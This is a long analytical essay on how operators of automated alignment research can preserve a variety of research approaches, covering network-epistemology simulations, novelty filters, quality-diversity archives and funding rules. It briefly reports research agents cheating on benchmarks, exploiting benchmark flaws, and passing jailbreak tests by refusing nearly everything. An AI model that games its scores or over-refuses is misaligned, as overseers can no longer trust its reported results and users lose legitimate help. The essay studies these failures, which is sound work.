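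If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to 0.56. She would have run another test and might have discovered the mistake.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in different networks. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. A "wheel" is a ring plus one person in the middle who exchanges results with everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and every researcher treats 1,000 patients per round. Each simulation ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

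Groups arranged in a cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network. With ten researchers, the cycle succeeded about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people and found that those with fewer links were generally more reliable. When only one person in a group of six was still testing the new treatment, the chance that nobody would be testing it a round later was almost three times as high in the complete network as in the most reliable one. However, the complete network was much faster, because favorable results also spread slowly around a cycle.

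Something like this seems to have happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954, a well-known gastroenterologist examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it took about thirty years for Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who later won a Nobel Prize, to revive it. That might have happened sooner if fewer people had read the 1954 study.

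### How often slow news helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other values and found that the benefit of sparse networks mostly disappeared. Zollman had believed that sparse networks were more reliable whatever the difference between the treatments.

With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the cycle's advantage over the complete network is below two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%. The advantage also shrinks when there are more researchers or each treats more patients per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, the cycle succeeds 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the cycle takes 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network 20.

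So keeping researchers apart helps only when there are few of them, they have little data and the options are nearly equal. Otherwise it just slows them down. Rosenstock and colleagues never found that the complete network did better than the cycle in this model, but other models favour connected networks. In Holman and Bruner's model, some researchers only want to sway the rest, and better-connected communities cope with them better. That could matter for automated research, because some agents in both Anthropic experiments cheated. In an overview of the field, Zollman (2025) also concludes that network structure and belief have no simple relationship.

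A forum that every agent can read, as in Anthropic's August runs, resembles the complete network. According to this model, hiding the forum would not have helped much with sycophancy, where the differences between methods were large and easy to see. The model also can't explain why directions seemed to help so much in April. The model's researchers know both options from the start and can only go wrong by dropping the better one, whereas the undirected April team's main problem seems to have been that it never tried some good methods.

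The choice between agendas looks more like the narrow range of cases in which it helps for news to spread slowly among researchers. Researchers get little evidence about which agenda is right, and they mostly learn about an agenda's prospects from people who work on it. If a laboratory takes everyone off agent foundations after two disappointing projects, it will probably learn nothing more about whether that was a mistake. But the researchers in Zollman's model get results that point to the truth on average. Evidence about agendas may be misleading however much of it a laboratory collects, and no change to who shares results with whom would fix that.

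The analogy also fails for starting beliefs. In Zollman's simulations, each researcher starts with a random belief between 0 and 1, so each has a 50% chance of preferring the old treatment. The chance that all ten researchers in a network prefer it is 1 in 1,024. If ten copies of one model shared a single random belief, the chance would be 1 in 2. When all ten prefer the old treatment, nobody tests the new one, so there are no results to share and the network doesn't matter. The 99.12% success rate also depends on 100 separate opinions, which 100 copies of one model don't have.

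Real copies would not agree perfectly, since their output varies from one run to the next. An operator can also tell half of them to test the new treatment regardless of what they believe. But if the copies mostly agree, hiding the leaderboard won't create disagreement.

### Followers and mavericks

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models, and in 2009 they proposed one in which researchers don't know the options in advance. Weisberg explains in his project description, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that each possible research approach is a point on a landscape, and the point's height is how much scientists would learn from that approach. Researchers discover the landscape's shape only by exploring it.

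Weisberg and Muldoon compared "followers", who copy approaches that have worked well for others, with "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have already tried. Followers did better when there were some mavericks around, but the results also suggest that a community of only mavericks would do better still, which would weaken the case for mixing the two.

A mixture makes more sense if the two groups do different jobs, with explorers looking for approaches far from anything others have tried and extractors working close to what others have found. Simulations show that this division of labor can help. But the explorers always make fewer significant discoveries than the extractors, so few people would volunteer to explore without an extra reward for novelty.

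Whether researchers benefit from copying each other also depends on the shape of the landscape. On a single smooth hill, they can reach the top by copying whoever is highest, and anyone who avoids the hill is wasting time. If there are several hills, copying may leave everyone on the first decent one. The April problem looks a bit like the second case, since the undirected agents gathered around self-training while the directed agents spread out and found something better. In August, the agents already knew from a survey where the best-known hills were. This is only a way to picture the results, because nobody has mapped either landscape.

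Automated researchers that read a survey and a leaderboard before each proposal behave much like followers. Making some of them mavericks should be easier than with people, because an operator can instruct them to avoid whatever is on the leaderboard. Mavericks make fewer discoveries themselves, but that doesn't matter if the operator judges the team by its combined results and doesn't shut down the agents with the lowest scores.

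This works best for methods within one problem, where an agent that tries a new approach soon gets a score. Agendas have no common score, so it would be much harder to tell whether an agent exploring a neglected one had found anything.

### Stubbornness

Some minority approaches survived because a few people refused to give up. Kitcher mentions Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it, and Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that moving continents would take impossibly large forces, but du Toit kept defending the theory and was right that continents move. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks chemistry still benefited from having someone give the old theory every chance.

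Stubbornness also preserves minority approaches in the models. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a 2010 version of Zollman's model in which researchers with more extreme starting beliefs kept the field diverse for longer. These stubborn researchers did best when they could see everyone's results, because they needed a lot of evidence to change their minds. A field benefits from disagreement for a while but eventually has to stop funding failed approaches, and stubborn researchers who saw only a few results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

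Rosenstock and colleagues think it makes more sense to have stubborn or exploratory researchers than to hide results from people who already have too few. They also examined a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers usually pick the option with the better record but sometimes try the other one. The cycle did better than the complete network when researchers tried the other option 5% of the time, but worse when they tried it 35% of the time. As before, these differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

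This may be the easiest human habit to copy in an automated programme. An operator can tell a few agents to stay on an approach for a fixed time, or have every agent pick an unpopular one in a set fraction of its attempts, while sharing all the results with everyone. The agents don't need to believe in the approach, but their instructions need to rule out leaving early, because the August agents who were allowed to abandon their assigned ideas soon converged.

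Human researchers, however, can be stubborn without anyone's permission, as du Toit was when other geologists thought he was wrong. They also have many employers and funders to choose from, and a few funders award some grants by lottery. Kitcher's laboratory director controls one group among many, so other groups can continue if the director makes a bad decision. An operator who runs every copy can put fifty agents on a neglected agenda within minutes, but can also remove all fifty the same afternoon, leaving nobody working on it.

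## Ways to keep different approaches going inside an automated programme

An operator can't count on ambition or stubbornness to keep copies of one model pursuing different approaches, so any variety has to come from how the operator sets up the programme. The operator has six main tools. Almost all the evidence on them concerns variety in methods, because most of the experiments gave agents one problem and one score.

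Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta have tested whether a lack of variety does any harm. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), they looked at 11,000 runs of AI agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning contests from Kaggle. Agents whose first five ideas covered more kinds of model tended to win more medals. But the stronger language models also had more varied ideas, so the variety may not have caused the extra medals.

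They therefore changed the instructions given to a single language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the contests. The normal instructions asked for something different each time, and the altered ones asked for similar ideas. With similar ideas, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points under one search procedure and 8.4 under another. About half of the drop came from two text-rewriting contests, where the agents ran out of time trying to get the same model working. Agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with that model too, but they had others to fall back on.

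So variety helped partly by protecting against bad code, and that protection matters less for a 2026 model that codes much better than R1. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect that the choice of ideas will still matter as coding improves, because agents will need to explore possible solutions efficiently. Their experiment compared normal instructions with instructions to produce similar ideas, so it doesn't show that adding variety to a normal team would help.

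### Assigned directions

Here the operator gives each agent a research direction and lets it choose its own methods. A vague direction such as "reweight the training data" takes a minute to write, but detailed proposals are far more expensive. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, so five ideas could cost $6,000. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in model use, at their estimate of $4 an hour per agent.

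Assigned directions seemed to help a lot in the April experiment and not at all in August. In an older test, *MLRC-Bench* (2025), agents working on machine-learning research problems received ideas from people or from another AI system, and neither source consistently improved their results. But the best agent in that study achieved only 9.3% of the improvement that people did, and agents that weak might have failed to use even good ideas.

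When Claude wrote research directions in advance for Wen and colleagues, its ideas leaned heavily towards self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them kept using computing on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it. Wen and colleagues saw this during development and did not confirm it at full scale. It suggests that the list of directions should come from a source other than the model's preferences, such as a researcher or a catalogue of method families from the literature.

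This tool can fail if agents drift away from their directions, as they did within about 20 methods in August. An operator can prevent this with software. In a side experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues used an automatic check to block any method outside the permitted kind before it reached training. The same check could hold each agent to its direction. But it would also stop an agent from leaving a bad direction, so an enforced direction needs an end date. In the sycophancy experiment, the team restricted to plain supervised fine-tuning, with any data it liked, proposed more methods than any other team and finished last.

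### Separate teams with delayed sharing

The operator can also run several teams separately and have them exchange results only on a set schedule. Designers of evolutionary search programs, which improve solutions by repeatedly altering the better ones, call such teams islands. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) gives a typical schedule from a search for programs that shorten prompts. Six islands form a ring, and after every three generations the best 15% of each island's programs move to its two neighbours.

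The main drawback of late sharing is that teams repeat each other's work and learn less from one another. Chen and colleagues got some idea of how much this matters by removing the shared forum from a sycophancy run, so that five agents worked without seeing one another's results. Their best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% in the normal set-up. These were single runs, and a difference of six points may be noise. In another single run, the agents lost internet access but kept a survey prepared in advance, and they closed 29.4%. That is also about six points from the normal result, and it is hard to see why losing the internet would help. The forum test was also harsher than late sharing, because the agents never shared anything.

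Wen and colleagues' development runs suggest that when agents share findings, it helps to share all of them. Copying all the findings into each agent's workspace worked better than either of two search tools for looking up other agents' findings, because an agent with a full copy could come across results it would not have known to search for. An operator who delays sharing could still copy everything across when the exchange happens.

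*Fork-and-Flush* (2026), which deals with agents that get stuck on one kind of solution, provides some evidence for separation. At intervals, its system copies an agent's files into several parallel branches. Each branch starts with an empty conversation and works alone for a fixed period, and then the agent continues from the branch with the highest score. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this did better than one continuous run with the same amount of computing. But the system discards every branch except the best, so an operator who wants to keep several approaches going would have to continue more than one.

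Separation also can't help if every team makes the same choice. Suppose a team without guidance has an 80% chance of settling on the approach the model picks most often. Three separate teams would then all settle on it 51% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figure, but Arcadia's repeated runs suggest it could be high. Separate teams are therefore more useful when each also has a different direction or a different survey to read.

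### A filter for novel proposals

To set up a novelty filter, the operator chooses a judge and a threshold. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 with web search as the judge, and told it to look for earlier work before giving a high score. It rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100, where 1 meant the field's default method and anything above 60 meant a combination or component that most researchers would not think of. Agents could train a model only if their proposal scored above 60. They could revise and resubmit as often as they liked, so a rejection used up one round of work but no training time.

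They ran this once on sycophancy and once on power seeking.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best method without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the best method with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Safety in behavioural audits with the filter | Worse | Much better |

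The filter worked as intended and did not lower benchmark scores. The audits are the more important test, and their results conflict. The novel method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking at every length of conversation, but barely safer than the untrained model on sycophancy. With only one run each, the difference could be due to the particular methods that happened to win.

The filter compared proposals with the published literature, not with each other, so a team could pass it repeatedly with versions of one surprising method. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether the filtered teams were more varied. An operator who wants variety within the team needs a judge that compares each proposal with the team's earlier work.

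Even that may not be enough. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a system that generates recommendations and uses a language model to check each new entry against the most similar existing ones. The collection kept growing, but its average diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because each new entry differed from its nearest neighbours but stayed within the range the collection already covered. In alignment research, an agent could similarly fill an archive with a hundred different data sets of non-sycophantic answers, all for the same kind of training.

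Simply telling agents to be more original could make their ideas more alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways to get varied product ideas from language models, scoring diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. Having an agent repeatedly revise its ideas to make them bolder greatly reduced diversity, to 0.575.

### Keeping the best result in each family

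Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution it finds of each kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to create training problems for language models, describes the steps. The operator chooses how to score solutions and which features sort them into the cells of a grid, then adds a few starting solutions. The program then picks a stored solution, changes it, works out which cell the result belongs in, and scores it. It stores the result if that cell is empty or if the result scores higher than the solution already there.

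This changes which results count as progress. A supervised fine-tuning method that closes 6% of the gap on sycophancy is a failure on a leaderboard where the top method closes 26.4%, but in an archive with a cell for supervised fine-tuning, where the current best closes 4.5%, it takes over the cell and agents can build on it. *GAE* (2026) gives a way to track this kind of progress by adding up the scores in all the filled cells. If the archive held only the top method, the supervised fine-tuning method and a self-distillation method at 18.7%, the new result would raise the total from 49.6 to 51.1 without changing the top score.

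Operators often combine the grid with islands. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), quality-diversity methods have worked well in robotics and games, and are now a core part of systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which language models evolve whole codebases. In a small comparison in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), agents designed kernels, the functions that determine which data points a statistical model treats as similar. Agents with a shared archive and a check for novelty against it made better predictions than agents that proposed each design independently. The independent agents lacked both the archive and the check, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped. The title of *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) suggests that an operator shouldn't expect one set-up to be best on every problem.

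Keeping more approaches going leaves fewer attempts for each. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 candidates per run and typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so most cells got one or two attempts. If an August team had spread its roughly 150 scored attempts evenly over eight method families, each family would have had about 19.

The choice of features can also defeat the archive's purpose. Operators tend to pick features that a computer can measure, such as the length or complexity of the code, so two programs in distant cells may rest on the same idea. Selecting by score can also reduce variety. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents whose edits narrow to the few that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system hasn't improved. An archive could then fill up with programs that look different but exploit the same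 flaw in the benchmark.

Wen and colleagues considered evolutionary search for their April system but preferred to let the agents decide what to try next. They accept that evolutionary search can maintain diversity aggressively, by giving extra weight to neglected directions with low scores. They object that it uses only the final score. If a method fails because its training became unstable, the search may drop the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the logs, correct a setting and run it again. This preference also comes from development runs. The two approaches seem compatible, though. The archive could determine which family gets the next attempt, and an agent could decide what to do with it.

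### Models from different developers

If copies of one model share the same blind spots, the laboratory could run models from several companies without changing how the agents work. It would have to pay competitors and let their models read its unpublished research, and those models may be worse at the job.

How much variety this adds depends on how different the companies' models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

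Whether two models came from the same developer made surprisingly little difference to how often their errors matched. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the 71 models, when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they come from different companies and about 62% if they come from the same one. Accuracy matters much more. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate for different companies rises to about 74%. A laboratory that wants the best available models from two developers is therefore choosing from the group whose errors are most alike.

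These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed because the question was flawed. Kim and colleagues' measure also ignores questions that only one model gets wrong, which are the ones where a second model helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes them in its measure. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong, 10 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer on 6 of those. Kim and colleagues' measure divides 6 by the 10 questions both got wrong, which gives 60%. The newer one divides by all 30 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 20%.

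In the earlier example of the safety papers, a 10% chance that the model had a blind spot limited the odds of safety to 10 to 1. If a second model had an independent 10% chance of a blind spot, the limit would be 100 to 1. If the second model had a blind spot 60% of the time when the first one did, the limit would be about 17 to 1. The 60% comes from exam questions and is only illustrative, but it shows that a second model could be worth having even if its blind spots were far from independent of the first model's.

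None of this measures whether models from different developers propose different research. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues, who found similar outputs across more than 70 models and attributed the similarity to training on human feedback, which most developers use. But a second developer's model may do work that the first declines, as GPT-5 did in UK AISI's tests.

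A cheaper option is to change the software around the model. Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 in two different search programs. Two types of model made up 70% of the agents' first ideas in one program, while it took four types to make up 68% in the other. *FML-bench* (2025) also found that research systems differed widely in diversity, and that among systems using the same language model, the more varied ones tended to do better. Both studies looked at the variety of methods used on scored tasks.

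### A problem statement and a measure for each agenda

With the last tool, the operator writes a problem for each agenda and supplies a way to measure progress on it. Agents then work on their assigned problems. Anthropic's experiments began this way, except that all the problems in August came from one agenda.

The best evidence that people should choose the problems also comes from product ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, ideas were among the most varied when a person picked the problem and a language model proposed the solution, with a diversity score of 0.739. People working without AI produced even more varied ideas. Choosing a product to invent is very different from choosing an alignment problem, but in both cases the person's choice keeps the model from starting with its usual one.

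Good measures take a lot of work. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to check, among other things, that the answers were correct and that the test produced the behaviour they cared about. Each failure needed three to five benchmarks and a hidden one, so someone had to read about 200 to 300 items per failure before the agents could start.

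A single benchmark would have been cheaper but nearly useless. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened it by 11.9% on a third. They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but none of the winning methods made any real difference on average to the benchmarks its team hadn't seen. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, and only a separate check for excessive refusals caught them.

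An agenda with one crude measure of progress may appear to be succeeding while its agents are only learning to score well on that measure. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. This could make measures for post-training much easier to create, but it would do little for agent foundations, which has no transcripts to start from.

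### Why a varied team can still neglect an agenda

Suppose a laboratory uses every tool except varied problem statements, and assigns all its agents to sycophancy. Their methods might be almost as varied as possible, but every agent would still be working on the same problem.

Each of these tools is applied to a problem that has already been chosen. The directions are ways to reduce sycophancy, the archive compares sycophancy scores, and the models from other developers get the same briefing as the first model.

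The tools could even make crowding out worse. If they help the sycophancy team score higher, a laboratory that allocates its budget by measured gains will move more of its agents to post-training. Problem statements do apply to whole agendas, but they help only the agendas that have one, and they are easiest to write for agendas that already have benchmarks.

### A sketch for agent foundations

Problem statements and an archive could be combined to give agent foundations a measure of its own. What follows is an untested proposal.

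A researcher in the field first writes a problem, such as defining an AI system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. She then lists precise requirements: any system that fits the definition should gain nothing by disabling its off switch, keep the switch working, report faults in it, and not press it unprompted. She hides a few more requirements from the agents, just as the benchmark in August was hidden.

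Each agent submits a definition, along with a proof for each requirement it claims the definition meets, and a proof checker verifies the proofs. The agent also has to describe at least one useful system that fits the definition. Otherwise, an agent could win with a definition that no system fits, because any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. Agents running another developer's model then look for systems that fit the definition but behave badly.

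The archive has a cell for each basic idea, such as adjusting the system's rewards, making it uncertain about its goal, or limiting the plans it considers. Each cell keeps the definition of that type that meets the most requirements. The earlier example, a system that expects the same reward whether or not someone presses the switch, would meet the first requirement and fail the second and third. An agent might fix this by rewarding the system for a working switch. The researcher might then notice that such a system could neglect its task to guard the switch, and add a requirement that rules this out.

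The main demand is on her time, and the archive limits how much of it the agents use. If each definition took two hours to read, she would need 300 hours to read all 150, but only 16 to read the winners in eight cells.

The measure would still be partly fuzzy. A definition can meet every requirement on the list and still miss something nobody thought to write down, and the list reflects the views of whoever wrote it. Some researchers would also say the hard part is finding the right problem, which the researcher in this sketch has already done. A few agents could propose new problems instead, but only people could judge them.

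Agent foundations can't lose its place in the archive by scoring lower than post-training, because the archive never compares a definition with a sycophancy score. But if the operator reassigns its agents after two months with little progress, the best definition in each cell will stay in the archive with nobody working on it.

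## Budget rules for laboratories and funders

An archive of definitions is useful only if somebody keeps working on it, and that depends on how the laboratory sets its budget. Five rules could determine each agenda's share of a laboratory's agents, computing and review hours, or of an outside funder's grants.

| Rule | What it needs | What happens in each budget round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected marginal gain | An estimate of what one more hour on each agenda would achieve | The next hour goes to the agenda with the highest estimate, until the budget runs out |
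| Protected shares | A list of agendas and a minimum for each | Each agenda gets its minimum, and another rule divides the rest |
| Bandit rule | A record of each agenda's successes and failures | Most effort goes to agendas with good records, and some goes to agendas with short ones |
| Staged funding | Milestones with dates and costs | Agendas that reach a milestone get a larger grant, and the others stop |
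| Partial lottery | Proposals and a quality threshold | Proposals below the threshold drop out, and a random draw decides among the rest |

### Expected marginal gain

If the estimates are right, few rules would do better than this one. In the earlier success-probability model, it finds the best division, giving the favourite the first 45 units and splitting the rest evenly. But nobody has reliable estimates for alignment agendas, so a laboratory would probably use past gains instead.

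Past gains can be a misleading guide to future progress, even when an agenda has good scores. In a 48-hour August run, about 80% of the progress came in the first 12 hours and 20% in the other 36, so the hourly rate was about 12 times higher in the early period. A manager who used the average for the whole run to predict the next hour's progress would expect nearly four times the late hourly rate.

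Under this rule, the laboratory also never starts an agenda that needs a minimum amount of work before it produces anything. If the first 30 hours on agent foundations achieve nothing, the expected gain from the first hour is zero, so the laboratory never works that hour. To avoid this, the laboratory has to compare blocks of work big enough to produce something.

### Protected shares and review hours

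In the earlier budget example, agent foundations fell to 1.5% of agent time after ten rounds. A protected share of 10% would have kept it at 10%. If someone then invented a good measure for it, agent foundations would overtake post-training in the sixth round instead of drawing level in the tenth.

Protecting an agenda's share of one resource doesn't help if the agenda runs out of another. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers have a total of 400 hours a quarter. A scorable agenda produces 200 results, and each takes 1.5 hours to check. That uses 300 hours and leaves 100 for all the other agendas combined.

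If three other agendas split those hours equally, each gets about 33. One of them, agent foundations, might have a protected 10% of the computing, which is probably more than it can use, and its agents might write 60 definitions a quarter. At two hours per definition, a reviewer could check 16 of them. If the scorable agenda's output rises by a third, to about 267 results, checking it takes all 400 hours, and nobody reads what the agent foundations agents write, even though that agenda keeps its agents and computing.

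So the laboratory has to protect review hours too. If it reserves 60 hours for each of the three smaller agendas, the scorable agenda keeps 220, enough to check 146 of its 200 results. The scorable agenda can manage with fewer checks because a fixed measure has already ranked its results. Reviewers could read the best 40 and a random 40 of the others in 120 hours.

Sampling misses some cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the August methods, and at that rate a random sample of 40 methods would contain no cheating 38% of the time. But only one of the 39 cheating methods reached the top three of its leaderboard, so the top results are the ones to read most carefully.

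Bowkis and colleagues suggest another way to save reading time. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, and its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This is only a proposal so far. If both agents are copies of the same model, the second might not notice what the first left out.

The value of review hours also depends on the reviewer's expertise. Someone who can judge a jailbreak result may be unable to judge a definition of shutdown, so 60 hours from a reviewer without the relevant expertise would not help agent foundations.

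### What an hour of research costs

Wen and colleagues reported a cost of about $22 per agent-hour in April, while Chen and colleagues put it at roughly $4 in August, against $150 an hour for human researchers. These figures cover different expenses, so they don't show that agents became five times cheaper in four months, or that an agent costs less than 3% as much as a person. The $22 includes the computing for experiments, while the $4 covers only running the Claude model that does the research, not the processors that train the target models. The $150 paid for people to write proposals and didn't cover the experiments that tested them. An hour of an agent's time and an hour of a person's also produce different amounts of work, of different quality.

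None of the three figures includes the cost of checking results. Five agents running for 48 hours make about 150 scored attempts, so each attempt takes 1.6 agent-hours and costs about $6 at the August rate. If a reviewer also costs $150 an hour, 1.5 hours of checking costs $225, about 35 times as much as the attempt. Even at $22 per agent-hour, an attempt costs only about $35, so cheaper agents would hardly reduce the total cost of a checked result.

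Costs differ between agendas as well. An agent that writes definitions and trains no models should cost little more than the $4, while one that studies failures over several days of work could cost far more than $22. A laboratory that sets shares in dollars needs a separate price for each agenda, including the cost of review.

### Thompson sampling

Bandit rules are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to learn which pays best while playing. The statistician William Thompson proposed one solution in 1933, which is to play each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best.

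A laboratory could choose which agenda to fund next by counting each agenda's finished projects as successes or failures. After s successes and f failures, it represents the agenda's unknown success rate with the probability distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1), whose average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Before the first project, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For each new project, a computer draws one random rate from each agenda's distribution, and the laboratory funds the agenda with the highest draw. An agenda with a short record has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a very high draw.

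Suppose post-training has had 11 successes and 7 failures, which gives an average of 0.6. Interpretability has no record at the laboratory, so its average is 0.5. A laboratory that always funded the agenda with the higher average would never try interpretability. Under Thompson sampling, interpretability has a 40% chance of getting the next project, because a draw from a flat distribution exceeds any given rate r with probability 1 − r, and post-training's rate is 0.6 on average.

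The chance then changes with interpretability's results. The table assumes that post-training's record stays the same.

| Interpretability's record | Chance of getting the next project |
|---|---|
| No projects yet | 40% |
| 3 successes in 4 projects | 64% |
| 1 success in 4 projects | 11% |
| No successes in 4 projects | 2% |

This is a sensible way to choose between methods for reducing sycophancy, where each attempt gets a score within hours. It works badly for an agenda that takes years to show whether it has succeeded. Suppose a laboratory starts four projects in agent foundations and none has a clear result after a year. If the laboratory records them as failures, the agenda's chance of getting another project drops to 2%. If it leaves them out, the chance stays at 40% as long as post-training's average is 0.6, and falls to 10% if that average rises to 0.9. Either way, the chance doesn't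 depend on the quality of the work in agent foundations.

Using the rule across agendas has two further problems. A "success" has to mean the same thing in each agenda, and a slightly better jailbreak score is hard to compare with a new theorem. The rule also maximizes the number of successes, so it can put the whole budget into two agendas that rely on the same assumption and could fail together.

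### Substitutes for a timely score

When an agenda has no score for measuring progress, one substitute is a milestone that experts set in advance. For interpretability, the milestone might be to build, within 18 months, a lie detector that works on a model its builders have never seen. A milestone has to be specific enough for people outside the agenda to tell whether the team has reached it. Otherwise the laboratory would be judging progress by somebody's general impression.

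Funders could also compare agendas by their forecasts. Before the next model exists, researchers on each agenda could write down how likely it is to fail certain tests. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, so lower scores are better. If an interpretability team gives an 80% chance that the model will fail an honesty test, the team scores 0.04 if it fails and 0.64 if it passes. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. A team that keeps beating simple guesses over many forecasts probably understands something about these models, though accurate forecasts of a bad test are weak evidence about alignment.

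Chen and colleagues propose training an AI forecaster in a similar way, by having it predict the new or rare failures of each model generation from what researchers knew about the previous one. They also suggest forecasting whether a research idea will work, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. A laboratory should be careful about using that kind of forecaster to divide a budget among agendas. The forecaster's training examples would come mostly from agendas whose results somebody could score, so it might learn to rate those agendas higher. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using test cases from research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, because the answers are known but the model has not seen them.

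An agenda could also earn credit when its researchers explain why another agenda's methods fail. In April, for example, an interpretability team could have examined the student model beforehand and predicted that the runner-up method would backfire on coding. That would have been a success for interpretability, even though no interpretability benchmark existed.

The team has to make its prediction before the test, because a failure is easy to explain afterwards. For example, the team could be told that five of ten post-training methods fail on a hidden benchmark, and be asked to name the five. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right.

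Scoring agendas by how well they predict the behavior of small models would suit interpretability much better than agent foundations. Some researchers expect the important failures to appear only in far more capable systems, and they can't prove it by predicting what small models do. For an agenda based on that expectation, a protected share of the budget with an end date seems better than a score that measures the wrong thing.

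### Staged funding

Staged funding lets a laboratory try more agendas for the same money. Suppose an agenda has three stages that cost 10, 30 and 100 units. Completing two agendas would cost 280 units. For 270, the laboratory could start eight agendas, continue with the best three and finish one.

The saving is worth having only if the milestones separate good agendas from bad ones, and every review risks ending a sound agenda by mistake. If that risk is 10% per review, a sound agenda reviewed every quarter has a 43% chance of surviving two years, compared with 90% if it is reviewed only once, at the end.

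The best-known evidence for longer, more patient funding comes from biomedical research. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared the careers of scientists and found that those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) did better than those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. HHMI funds its investigators for longer, leaves the work more open-ended and tolerates early failure, while the NIH has shorter review cycles and asks for more concrete proposals.

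The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". It also expresses doubt that the model would scale, since HHMI concentrates on a narrow elite, and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure whether it would. HHMI also chose its scientists, so the effect of its funding terms is hard to separate from the effect of picking very good people.

A scientist who has to renew a grant soon may avoid a risky idea. This pressure would only partly carry over to automated researchers. A copy of a model has no career to protect, but the people who direct the agents do, and they might well choose safer projects if they face a review every quarter. Slow work also needs time before anyone can judge it, even when agents do it.

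### Partial lotteries

The argument for a lottery is that reviewers often disagree. *Silicon Reviewers* (Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj) reports that agreement between peer reviewers is around 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and that a quarter of funding decisions would change with different reviewers. If reviewers can reject hopeless proposals but can't rank the rest, choosing among the rest at random should work nearly as well as relying on the reviewers' rankings.

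*Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin 2019) simulates how different funding rules affect a whole field. It uses a version of Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, a grid of possible projects with similar ones close together. A scientist works on one project for two to seven years, adds its value to the field's total, and then applies for a grant to move to the best neighbouring project. Newcomers with randomly placed projects compete for the same grants, and about one application in five succeeds.

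The first rule resembles peer review. The funder picks the most valuable projects, but only from those within two squares of earlier work, because reviewers can't judge anything less familiar. The second rule is a pure lottery. The third, which Avin calls "triage", spends half the money on the best familiar projects and half on a lottery among unfamiliar ones. For comparison, Avin included an imaginary funder who knows the true value of every project.

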